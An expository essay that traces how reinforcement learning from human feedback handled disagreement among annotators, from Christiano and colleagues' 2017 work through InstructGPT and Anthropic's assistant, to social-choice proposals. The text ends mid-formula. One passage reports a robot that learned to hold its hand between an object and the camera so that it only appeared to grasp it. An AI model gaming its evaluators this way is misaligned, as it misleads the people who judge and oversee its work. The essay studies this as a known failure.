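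The lottery removes the need for a single score, but it doesn't protect a minority. If 70% of users always prefer A to B and 30% always prefer B, A is a Condorcet winner and the lottery picks it every time. Dudík and colleagues allowed the choice to depend on context, such as a description of the user, so a search engine that could recognise the two groups could show each group the results it prefers.

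## Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, 2017

Before 2017, researchers who trained robots from human judgments usually relied on one person, or on a program that stood in for one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the approach up to large neural networks and paid several contractors to make the comparisons. To account for human error, they assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This was reasonable for most of their experiments, because the tasks had known scores and the contractors had instructions about what to prefer. But the same formula also fits a group in which nobody answers at random and 5% of people want the exact opposite of what the others want.

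### From video clips to a reward

Christiano and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI and DeepMind, were interested in goals that people can recognise but find hard to write down, such as a robot scrambling an egg. Reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of experience, so a person can't rate everything a program does while it learns. The researchers therefore asked people for feedback on less than 1% of what the program did, trained a reward model on those judgments, and used it to reward the program the rest of the time.

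The method runs three processes side by side. The program acts in a game or simulation and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of the reward predicted by a reward model. Software picks pairs of clips of this behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a human, who says which is better. The reward model trains on the answers collected so far, which changes the rewards the program receives.

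The reward model gives a number to each step of a clip, and the clip's score is the sum of those numbers. If R₁ and R₂ are the scores of two clips,

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. An Atari clip has 25 steps, so if the reward model gives 0.1 to every step of one clip and 0.02 to every step of another, the clips score 2.5 and 0.5. With a gap of 2, the predicted chance that the human will choose the first clip is 88%. Because each score is a sum over steps, human judgments about whole clips can train the model to assign rewards to individual steps.

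Fitting the model means minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

−μ₁ ln P − μ₂ ln(1 − P),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the shares of the label that go to each clip. A choice of clip 1 makes μ₁ equal to 1 and μ₂ equal to 0, which leaves −ln P, the same penalty that engineers later used for chatbot replies.

### Ties and unanswerable questions

The contractors could answer without choosing a winner. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, shows a screen with four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, and can't tell. Christiano and colleagues split the label equally between the two options for a tie and left "can't tell" answers out of the data.

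The loss for a tie is lowest when the two clips have equal scores. Two ties on the same pair affect the reward model exactly as one vote for each clip does, even though the two people agree in the first case and disagree in the second. The buttons recorded this difference, which a forced choice would have hidden, but it had no effect on training.

Excluding "can't tell" responses makes sense when a pendulum has swung off the side of the screen, one of the cases in the instructions. But the contractors could also press this button when they found a clip hard to evaluate. Someone who thought one clip was better in one respect and worse in another might have pressed it, and the training data would then have omitted that conflict.

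Each entry in the database consisted of two clips and a label. It did not identify the contractor who gave the label, so the entries alone could not show whether one contractor repeatedly disagreed with the others.

### A 10% chance of a random answer

Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, mistakes almost disappear when one clip is much better than the other. The worse clip is chosen 12% of the time if the reward gap is 2, but only about once in 150 comparisons if the gap is 5. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic because people have a constant chance of making an error, however large the gap. Their contractors typically answered in three to five seconds and could use the arrow keys, so some of them must have occasionally pressed the wrong key.

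To allow for this, the researchers assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Half of the random answers favour A, so

P(A over B) = 0.9 × 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) + 0.05,

where d is A's score minus B's. However large the gap, this probability stays between 5% and 95%.

If 70 of 100 labels favour A, the model treats ten as random, five on each side, which leaves 65 for A and 25 for B. The fitted gap is then ln(65/25), or 0.96, instead of ln(70/30), or 0.85. If 90 labels favour A, the same subtraction leaves 85 for A and 5 for B, and the gap rises from 2.20 to 2.83.

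| Labels for A and B | Gap in the plain model | Gap with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 70 and 30 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 90 and 10 | 2.20 | 2.83 |
| 95 and 5 | 2.94 | no finite gap |

The correction widens the majority's lead because five labels are a larger fraction of the minority's total than of the majority's. It also limits how much one surprising label can change the scores. If A leads by 5 points and a new label favours B, the penalty is 5.01 in the plain model and 2.88 with the correction, and the label pulls the two scores together about a ninth as strongly. This works well for accidental labels, but it gives the same reduced weight to labels from someone who consistently prefers B.

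The two cases can even produce identical data. Suppose that nobody answers at random, but 5% of the contractors have the opposite preferences from everyone else. Whenever the rest prefer A by some gap, these contractors prefer B by the same gap. If P is the plain Bradley–Terry probability for the rest, a randomly chosen contractor picks A with probability

0.95 × P + 0.05 × (1 − P) = 0.9 × P + 0.05.

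Assuming that 10% of answers are random gives the same formula as Crowd-BT, the earlier model of annotator reliability, with every annotator's reliability set to 0.95. The correction is needed because some contrary answers persist however large the gap in predicted reward. A small group with firm opposing preferences could produce this pattern just as well as people who occasionally press the wrong key.

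Few real minorities disagree with the majority about everything, so the exact match is a special case. The correction also accounts for little of what happens to a minority. If the program has to choose between behaviours A and B, it will learn A whether the gap is 0.85 or 0.96. The size of the gap matters when the program has to trade one reward against another, such as accepting a worse clip now for a better one later.

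The evidence for the 10% figure is thin. Christiano and colleagues wrote that early experiments had found the correction helpful, and cited tests in which they removed parts of the method one at a time. Those tests cover question selection, the use of several networks, clip length and other choices, but not the random answers. They also used synthetic labels without human errors, so they would have been a poor test of the correction. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that Christiano and colleagues never explained how they chose 0.1, and estimates the rate from data instead. Estimating the rate is better than guessing it, but if the labels are anonymous, the estimate still can't separate mistakes from opposing preferences.

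Later researchers built the same interpretation into their simulations. The benchmark *B-Pref* (2021) tests learning methods on artificial teachers that follow the Bradley–Terry model, then reverses their answers with some fixed probability. Reversing 5% of answers is equivalent to making 10% of them random. The teachers can also be short-sighted or skip a question, but their answers are all based on one true reward. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) simulates crowds of 7, 11 or 15 users to study how error rates affect learning. Its formula gives each user a different degree of randomness and short-sightedness but the same reward, so any disagreement between users is an error by construction. Most of the resulting error rates are between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% that an earlier study observed in people.

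### Disagreement between networks

Christiano and colleagues use "disagreement" to mean disagreement between copies of the reward model, not between annotators. They normally trained three copies, each on a different random sample of the labels. The software drew ten times as many pairs of clips as the contractors would see, had each copy predict the contractor's choice, and sent the contractors the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

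A pair is a good candidate for a human to judge if the three copies give clip A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, but not if all three give it 50%. If the contractors are evenly and firmly split over some kind of behaviour, and many of their labels are already in the database, all three copies will tend to predict 50%. The software will then stop selecting pairs that show that behaviour, precisely because the labels have already measured the split well. High variance among the copies means that the labels collected so far leave the prediction uncertain, not that people disagree.

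The researchers called this way of choosing questions a crude approximation, and found that in some tasks it worked worse than choosing at random. They used it because they wanted to train the program with as few human answers as possible. Asking a second person about a pair someone has already judged looks wasteful by that standard, since a new pair will usually improve the reward model more.

Christiano and colleagues reported that about 5,000 labels took five hours of work, which they priced at roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for a day of computing. Collecting five labels for each pair would have raised the labour cost to about $180 or, for the same money, cut the number of different pairs to 1,000. They did not give this as a reason for not measuring disagreement, but researchers trying to limit the number of human labels have little incentive to collect several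 for the same pair.

### People compared with the score

Eight of the tasks were simulated robot exercises, such as making a one-legged robot hop forwards, and seven were Atari games. Each task already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the program and used to measure how well it had learned. In the Atari games, they also covered the on-screen score with a black patch.

The researchers could also use the hidden reward to replace the contractors with a synthetic annotator that always chose the clip with more reward. Comparing the two kinds of label gives an estimate of how much is lost by asking people. On the robot tasks, the researchers used 700 human labels and compared the results with those from 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic labels. Depending on the task, a human label was between half as useful as a synthetic one and equally useful. On the Atari games, they used 5,500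 human labels. On most games, these did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic labels, which is 40% fewer.

The researchers suggested three explanations for the shortfall on Atari. The contractors may have made mistakes. They also worked at an uneven pace, so too many labels may have come from one stage of the program's learning. Finally, there may have been "inconsistency between different contractors labeling the same run". The researchers added that improvements to the pipeline for outsourcing labels could address "the latter problems", which seems to mean both the uneven pace and the inconsistency.

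Christiano and colleagues noticed that the people training a single program might judge differently, and they treated this as a problem with how the work was organised. This is fair for an Atari game, because the contractors were all supposed to be helping the program play well, and two who applied different standards could have been given clearer instructions.

The paper's results can't show how much the inconsistency mattered. Each result from human labels comes from a single training run, while the results from synthetic labels are averages of three runs on Atari and five on the robot tasks, so part of any difference may be luck. One of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the robot tasks because time was short. On Qbert, the program trained on human labels never got past the first level, and the researchers suspected that short clips of the game are confusing.

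The conference version of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* reports the same 40% figure but omits the sentence that lists the three explanations, so it lacks the remark about contractors differing from one another.

Human labels sometimes did better than the hidden reward. In the driving game Enduro, a program that starts by acting at random rarely overtakes another car, so it gets little guidance from the game. The human labellers tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the program learned more from their labels than a standard learning method did from the game's own reward. On a task with Ant, a four-legged robot, human labels beat synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that was standing upright. Christiano and colleagues were able to recognise these departures from the score as useful information because the labellers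 had departed from it in the same direction and the program's score had improved.

### Who decided what was better

The contractors had little freedom to apply their own tastes. Their general instruction was to pick the clip in which "better things happen", and a guide explained what that meant for each task. For the hopping robot, movement to the right mattered most, and height was the tiebreaker. For Ant, standing upright came first and speed second. For a robot arm reaching for a red dot, the guide ranked staying at a middling distance throughout the clip above spending part of it near the dot and part far away.

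Before labelling an Atari game, the contractors had to play it for five minutes. Under the guide for the shooting game BeamRider, hitting enemy ships was good and being hit was very bad. If a clip began after the player had died, the contractors were supposed to treat the play as average.

This is much closer to Bradley's trained tasters than to his consumer panel. If two contractors disagree about which robot moved further to the right, at least one of them is wrong. A few judgments remained open, such as how many enemy ships would make up for being hit once in BeamRider. The guide did not specify this, so one contractor could consistently have valued attack more than another. But the researchers could answer that question too, using the game's scoring.

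Whoever wrote the guide had therefore chosen the goal, and the contractors' job was to report how well each clip served it. The researchers did not need to ask how to combine the contractors' different wishes, because they were not trying to measure those wishes.

Unlike the paper's other tasks, its three new behaviours had no existing score. The hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, a two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800, and a car in Enduro learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray compare the learned backflip with one from a reward function that they had spent two hours writing by hand, and call the hand-written version "a lot less elegant". Elegance is a matter of taste, so a group of contractors might not have agreed about which backflips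 were better.

The authors, however, supplied the feedback for all three behaviours themselves. The contractors' guide includes an entry for keeping level in Enduro, but the paper says the authors trained that behaviour. To judge success in such cases, they would start from a goal expressed in words and ask one person how well the program had met it. The paper reports results from several contractors on tasks with a score, and from the authors on tasks without one. It has no experiment in which a group of people whose tastes might differ trained a program on something that had no right answer.

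Both companies' announcements describe a single person giving feedback. OpenAI refers to "the human evaluator" and DeepMind to "a human operator", and both diagrams show one human. But Leike and colleagues close with the hope that the work will lead to AI "that works with and for all of humanity". They do not discuss what should happen when people want different things, a question their experiments did not raise.

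OpenAI warned that the method is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct. It gave the example of a robot that was supposed to pick up an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Many evaluators would make the same mistake, so it does not help to assume that 10% of answers are random or to average over more people who see the same view. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture so that evaluators could judge depth.

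The NIPS reviewers of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) did not ask about differences between people either. The first reviewer asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one, and suspected that people judge a clip by where it is leading as well as by what happens in it. The second considered the paper a trivial extension of earlier methods. The third also found it incremental, and was unconvinced by the explanation of why synthetic labels sometimes worked better than the true reward. These were more natural concerns for experiments on robots and games with known scores.

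### What the researchers cited

The 2017 paper's reference list suggests that it drew directly on only some of the earlier work on preference learning. For their formula, Christiano and colleagues cite Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, Luce's book on individual choice, and a 1957 paper by the psychologist Roger Shepard on how people generalise from one stimulus to another. They also compare the reward model with Elo's chess ratings, although the conference version omits this comparison.

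"Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" cites robotics research on learning from one trainer for its overall method. It states that its basic approach is the same as that of Akrour and colleagues, and that its way of asking for comparisons closely follows Wilson and colleagues. It also describes the work as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a 2016 framework defined as a game in which one human and a robot both try to maximise the human's reward.

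"Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" does not cite Thurstone. It is linked to him indirectly, through Wilson and colleagues and, before them, Chu and Ghahramani, but it uses a logistic curve in place of his bell curve. Its citations therefore give little support to the claim that it inherited Thurstone's view of disagreement. It inherited a kind of formula, and most of the sources it cites for that formula describe either one person choosing or two players competing.

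The list also contains nothing by Dawid and Skene, Snow and colleagues, or the designers of Crowd-BT, and nothing from social choice theory. This is weak evidence about what the authors knew, since researchers leave out many things they have read and conference papers have limited space. But it does count against the idea that they took their treatment of disagreement from research on combining crowdworkers' labels. As in that research, they paid non-experts to make quick judgments, gave them a page of instructions, and used the pooled answers as training data. They did not adopt its tools for estimating each worker's reliability or its practice of collecting several labels for each item.

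The 2017 paper cites Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, which could have helped because it includes a test for whether judges disagree. To run the test on the 2017 labels, the researchers would have needed to know which contractor gave each answer.

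## From robot clips to text: annotator agreement in language models, 2018–2022

When researchers moved from Atari games to text, they no longer had a game score to show which option was better. A contractor who preferred the worse of two game clips had made a mistake, but an annotator who prefers the shorter of two accurate summaries may just like short summaries. Between 2019 and 2022, three teams at OpenAI and one at Anthropic nevertheless trained language models with essentially the 2017 formula. The teams measured how often people agreed, and those at OpenAI also discussed why people disagreed. Their main remedy was to choose and train annotators more carefully rather than change the formula.

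### The same penalty for text

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Annotators saw four outputs and picked the best. If r is the reward model's score for an output, the penalty for one choice is

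−ln( e^(r(chosen)) / sum of e^(r) over all four outputs ).

This is Luce's choice rule, and with two outputs it becomes the Bradley–Terry penalty.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to comparing two outputs at a time and focused on Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained the larger model GPT-3 to carry out users' requests and called the result InstructGPT. Their annotators ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine replies gives 36 pairs, and its penalty is the average of the 36 Bradley–Terry penalties.

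None of these three formulas includes the annotator's identity. They also omit the 2017 allowance for random answers, so the ordinary randomness of the Bradley–Terry model has to account for every contrary label.

Ranking saves time but removes one clue to an annotator's consistency. Pairs taken from a single ranking can never form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, so Kendall and Babington Smith's test for inconsistent judges would find nothing. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that the pairs from one ranking are closely related. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they processed each ranking as a unit. They treated the dependence between pairs as a training problem rather than as information about the annotator.

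### How often people agreed

Some of the published agreement figures compare two annotators, while others compare an annotator with a researcher. The 2019 figures look low partly because people were choosing among four outputs, where two people guessing at random would agree only 25% of the time.

| | Outputs shown | Two annotators | Annotator and researcher | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
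| Ziegler and colleagues, cheerful style | 4 | 38% | 44% | 62% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 4 | 46% | 38% | 61% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, training data | 2 | 72% | 73% | – |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries from one model | 2 | – | 77% | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 4 to 9, ranked | 73% | – | – |

In their main text, Ziegler and colleagues report 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and annotators, but in their appendix they report the same figures as the agreement between pairs of annotators. The appendix is more likely to be right because it includes the full breakdown and an explanation of the estimates.

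Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers who trained its chatbot agreed about 63% of the time when choosing between two replies.

All these estimates come from small parts of the data, because most comparisons had only one judge. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five annotators each. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10–20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool, but otherwise usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. At Anthropic, a crowdworker chatted with the model and chose between two replies at each turn. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes the resulting data as pairs of replies, with one crowdworker's choice for each pair.

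The agreement rates that Ouyang and colleagues called "quite high" for such a complex task fell short of the older standards of language research. If agreement by chance is 50%, a 72% agreement rate gives a kappa of 0.44, and Carletta's convention required at least 0.67 for even tentative conclusions.

An average agreement of 72% can also result from different patterns. Annotators might split 83 to 17 on every pair, or they might be unanimous on 44% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest.

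A result from Stiennon and colleagues helps to choose between these patterns. On comparisons with enough labels, the most common answer of three annotators matched the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single annotator. If people were either unanimous or evenly divided on each comparison, a majority of three would match a researcher no more often than one person does. If instead every comparison had a right answer and everyone, researchers included, found it 83% of the time, two people would agree 72% of the time and a majority of three would agree with a researcher 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%.

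A population firmly split 83 to 17 on every comparison would give the same 72% and 78%, so these figures don't by themselves justify treating disagreement as noise. The experiment shows that more labels would have measured the majority's view more accurately, whatever the reason for the minority's view.

### Difficult choices

Ziegler and colleagues wrote that their questions had no unambiguous right answer, and that people who understood the task in the same way and tried to be consistent still disagreed often. They therefore did not think disagreement was mainly due to carelessness. Annotators typically chose between summaries that each had some fault and had to decide which fault mattered most, which the researchers themselves found hard.

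"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) reported that ambiguity in judging summaries made it hard to spot bad workers and to interpret results. It put the word "noise" in quotation marks and argued that collecting more labels and averaging them would not solve all the practical difficulties. It suggested asking people to describe what was wrong with a summary instead, since two people may disagree about its worst fault and still accept that each has found a real one. The paper didn't discuss whether averaging would be fair to the people outvoted.

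Stiennon and colleagues give an example of such a choice. A woman whose mother left when she was 14 writes on Reddit that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress and can't get her bridal party together. One summary includes both worries but adds doubts about trying on dresses, which she never quite expresses. The other is accurate but covers only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four annotators chose the fuller summary and three chose the accurate one.

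The instructions listed the qualities of a good summary roughly in order of importance, with "essence" above "accuracy", but warned that there were no strict rules for trading one off against another, so either choice is defensible. The researchers picked this case from ten on which annotators were closely divided, so it illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of how common it was.

Stiennon and colleagues believed that "substantial noise comes from comparisons being quite difficult and subjective". This combines two different explanations, since a careful reader may get a difficult comparison wrong, while two careful readers may disagree on a subjective one and both be right. The researchers agreed with each other on between 65% and 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion either corrected oversights or led them to adopt a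 common standard.

### The case for screening

OpenAI had good reason to supervise its annotators more closely after its 2019 experiment. The summarisation models trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Annotators preferred these summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles.

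Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy, and they saw a mismatch between the quality they wanted and what the annotators were judging. Their system also collected labels while the model trained, so the reward model might already have learned from a poor worker's answers by the time they identified that worker.

The instructions may have been partly to blame. The researchers had told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. When the researchers checked the summaries, the copying model was accurate on 26 of 30 Reddit posts and 29 of 30 articles, while a model trained on human-written summaries was accurate on 8 and 19.

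Stiennon and colleagues later found the same preference in a new set of annotators, who liked the first three sentences of a news article better than its human-written summary. This time, the researchers reviewed 20 of the 143 cases by hand, choosing those in which annotators had favoured the copied sentences most strongly. Thirteen of the human-written summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that was not in the article. The researchers generally agreed with the annotators. The check showed that a suspicious pattern in the labels was largely sound, which is a reason to check labels without assuming that the researcher is right.

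The researchers on the 2020 project defined their goal as producing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". They hired annotators because they couldn't make all the comparisons themselves. They gave recruits from the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies paid training, sometimes telling them immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They then kept monitoring agreement, discussed disputed cases in office hours and video calls, and fired the lowest performers.

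With this goal, an annotator resembles one of Bradley's trained tasters, and any departure from the researchers' judgment counts as an error. Comparing annotators' choices with that judgment catches people who click at random or ignore the instructions, but it can't distinguish them from people who read the summaries carefully and value different things.

### What screening removes

Suppose 100 people apply. Sixty share the researchers' taste, thirty have another taste, and ten guess. The two tastes conflict on 30% of pairs, and everyone except the guessers picks the output they prefer 90% of the time. The researchers test the applicants by comparing their choices with the researchers' own.

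| Applicants | Agreement with the researchers' preferences | Agreement with their own earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60 who share the researchers' taste | 90% | 82% |
| 30 with another taste | 66% | 82% |
| 10 who guess | 50% | 50% |

With a long enough test and a pass mark of 75%, only the sixty pass. Agreement between two randomly chosen annotators rises from 69% to 82%. Removing the guessers alone would have raised it only to 73%, so most of the improvement comes from excluding the thirty. On a pair where the tastes conflict, the share of labels for the researchers' favourite rises from 62% to 90%, and the fitted score gap rises from 0.49 to 2.20. No later analysis of the labels could recover the thirty's preferences. Asking applicants the same questions twice would have identified the guessers without excluding the thirty.

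The real effect was probably smaller. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out labels from workers with lower agreement did not improve the reward model, and that including low-confidence labels was better than omitting them. These workers had already passed the training stage, so the finding on agreement does not cover people rejected at that stage, but it suggests that low agreement was not a reliable sign of worthless labels.

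InstructGPT provides more direct evidence. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of annotators from the same suppliers without a screening test and kept their labels out of training. Members of this group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the annotators who had passed the test. If screening had mainly selected like-minded people, the screened group should have agreed more. This suggests that screening didn't cause much of the agreement at OpenAI, but it doesn't prove that screening was harmless, because the two groups may have judged material of different difficulty.

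### Letting crowdworkers decide

Anthropic deliberately screened less. Bai and colleagues wrote that they did not try to define "helpful" and "harmless", and mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words for themselves. They reviewed about 20 workers who had produced roughly 80% of the early data, mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They did not filter workers by agreement. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return on their money as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

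Bai and colleagues later found 63% agreement, which they called "poor" compared with OpenAI's. Lighter screening could explain part of the difference, but so could the task. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own requests and chose which reply to continue with, while a researcher reading the exchange later had to guess what they had wanted. The estimate also rests on only about 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues suspected were unrepresentative because their reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

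They also tested whether the reward model's scores predicted people's choices at the rates the Bradley–Terry formula implies. For helpfulness the match was very good, so a reply that scored 1 point higher was preferred about 73% of the time. They concluded that people would prefer high-scoring replies at a predictable rate, provided that the crowdworkers represented them well. The test supports using the scores to forecast how crowdworkers will split, but it can't explain why they disagree.

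Crowdworkers could also indicate how strongly they preferred a reply. The researchers discarded the weakest preferences and counted the others equally, so someone who found a reply intolerable had the same influence as someone who moderately preferred the alternative. The strength ratings could have shown whether a minority cared more than the majority.

### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

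Ouyang and colleagues had the hardest task to define, because their prompts came from OpenAI's customers and covered almost anything. Nearly half were requests to generate text, such as a story or an advertisement. In the reward model's training data, contractors marked about 7% of prompts as sensitive and 8% as requests for opinionated content, but only 1% as requests for a moral judgment. Contractors therefore probably had few moral disputes, though they often faced questions of taste.

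About 40 contractors did the work. OpenAI wanted people who would notice harmful content and be sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. But its test partly measured whether applicants agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and how to rank replies. An applicant who knew that a group would take offence where the researchers saw none would therefore have lost marks.

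The researchers also decided how annotators should choose when good qualities conflicted. They told annotators to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. An annotator could therefore reverse her choice between the same two replies without changing her own values.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had merely learned the habits of particular people. They divided the annotators into five groups, trained on four groups at a time, and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose labels the model had trained on. This is good evidence that the model would work for new annotators hired in the same way, but weak evidence that the annotators wanted the same things. If every group contained the same mixture of two tastes, the model would predict a new group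 as well as the old ones while always predicting the majority's preference.

"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback", the paper that introduced InstructGPT, says in a section headed "Who are we aligning to?" that the model was not aligned to human preferences in general. It was trained on the preferences of paid contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who followed instructions written by the researchers. The researchers also settled doubtful cases. Customers supplied the prompts, and for most of the project OpenAI chose those customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which biased the group towards OpenAI's networks. The paper does not claim that any of these people were the right source of preferences. It also says that no system can match everyone's preferences at once, and suggests models that different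 groups could adapt to their own values.

Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that their annotators disagreed on many examples, and that most comparisons had a single label "for cost reasons". More labels would have helped to find the cases where one model could not suit all the annotators. In those cases, they wrote, the average preference may be the wrong target. If a text particularly affects a minority group, the preferences of annotators from that group should perhaps count for more. Stiennon and colleagues had given a similar warning in 2020. They considered a good summary fairly easy to define, but thought that researchers' labels would probably be the wrong standard for tasks where people disagree about what the model should do.

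The InstructGPT formula nevertheless gives every annotator's ranking equal weight. The mathematical change needed to weight them differently would have been easy. Suppose 70 labels favour A and 30 labels, all from members of an affected minority, favour B. Tripling the penalty for each of the minority's labels makes the weighted count 70 to 90, and the fitted reward gap moves from 0.85 in A's favour to 0.25 in B's. OpenAI had records of who had labelled what, which it needed to divide the annotators into five groups. It would still have had to identify the annotators in the affected group and justify a weight of three instead of two.

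## Who raised the aggregation question before 2023, and why it was set aside

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked whose preferences an AI system should follow and how to trade off the preferences of different users, but ruled both questions out of scope. Three of them had also written *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* the year before, so people who developed the standard method were aware of the aggregation question. By then, another group had built a system to address it, using Thurstone's equation.

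### Early statements of the question

Leike and his colleagues cited two earlier papers on the question. Seth Baum had argued that anyone who wants an AI system to follow society's combined views must decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and that designers can't leave these decisions to the system. Mahendra Prasad had also applied social choice theory to AI values. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) lists social choice theory as one of the two main kinds of proposal for general AI systems. The other relies on people's opinions converging under ideal conditions, which would leave little to aggregate.

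Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) addressed human feedback directly. Amanda Askell had presented an early version of it as a poster at NIPS 2017, the conference that published the paper on learning from human preferences. She was later the first author of an Anthropic paper on aligning chatbots.

Most of Eckersley's theorems concern conflicts between principles, not between people. A rule that maximises total wellbeing ranks an enormous population with lives barely worth living above a smaller, very happy one. A rule that maximises average wellbeing can rank adding a few people in torment above adding many people whose lives are good but below average. One person may find both results unacceptable, so the conflict would remain even with a single annotator.

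He mentioned Arrow's theorem but set it aside, arguing that an AI system might be able to compare the strength of different people's preferences and might not need to guard against dishonest voters. But honesty is not one of Arrow's requirements, and choices between two options do not show whether one person cares more than another.

Eckersley's argument about feedback is stronger. He wrote that if a neural network trained on human choices ranks every outcome, the conflicts will persist, because supervisors will reproduce them in their choices between pairs. He also noticed that when someone could not choose, existing systems either took the options to be about equally good or treated the answer as no information. The 2017 paper had done both, the first for ties and the second for "can't tell" answers. Eckersley wanted systems to also allow for a person who is torn between two objectives.

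Eckersley proposed building uncertainty into the objective as a remedy, and he proved how much is necessary. Suppose three principles require A over B, B over C and C over A. Every ranking breaks at least one of these requirements. If a system spreads its confidence over several rankings, the probabilities of breaking each requirement must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one must be 1/3 or more. With n principles in the cycle, that minimum is 1/n.

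In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, questioned the "simple thesis" that researchers can work out how to align an AI system first and load whatever values they like later. He wrote that some people who held this thesis also tacitly assumed that the philosophical questions could wait. Gabriel doubted it because the alignment method may restrict which values researchers can load. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, which suits utilitarianism better than individual rights, since a right limits what may be done to one person for the benefit of others.

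Gabriel also pointed out that when a system learns values from data, someone still has to decide whose behaviour to include, and therefore whose values the system learns. He thought the central task was to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, not to discover the true moral theory.

### Several people and one robot

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which the 2017 paper had cited, from one human to many. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell, who had helped invent the original framework, were co-authors. In the original, the human and the robot share one reward, so the human has good reason to teach the robot honestly. With several people, the robot maximises a combination of their rewards, such as the sum or the lowest, and each person may gain by misleading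 it.

Suppose a robot sets a thermostat to the average of the temperatures that two people demonstrate. One wants 18 degrees and demonstrates 18. The other wants 21, so she should demonstrate 24 to bring the average to 21.

Fickinger and colleagues tested this kind of exaggeration in a simulated grid, where they inferred a single reward from two people's pooled demonstrations. The second person did best by demonstrating her real preferences when the two had similar goals, but did better by misrepresenting them when their goals differed more.

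They also adapted a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. If people care much more about what the robot does later than about the demonstration itself, only two kinds of deterministic rule give everyone a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do. One limits the robot to two possible outcomes, and the other lets a single person decide. The researchers proposed having people demonstrate their preferences through work that also earns them rewards, so that they would earn less by lying. In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) presented a mechanism of this type in which honesty is the best strategy, no single person decides, and more than two outcomes are possible.

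Strategic exaggeration is less of a worry for RLHF when the annotators are contractors who may never use the product. It would matter more if customers knew their votes would change how a chatbot treats them.

### A voting system for driverless cars

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used data from Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a driverless car should do if its brakes fail. Each question offers two outcomes, such as killing the passengers or killing pedestrians crossing on a red light. The data contained 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.

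The researchers described each outcome by 23 features, including the number of people involved, whether they were passengers, and counts of characters such as "elderly man" and "female doctor". They gave each voter a separate list of weights, w, so that an outcome with features x has the typical value w · x, the weighted sum of its features. The probability that this voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is

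P(x over z) = Φ(w · x − w · z),

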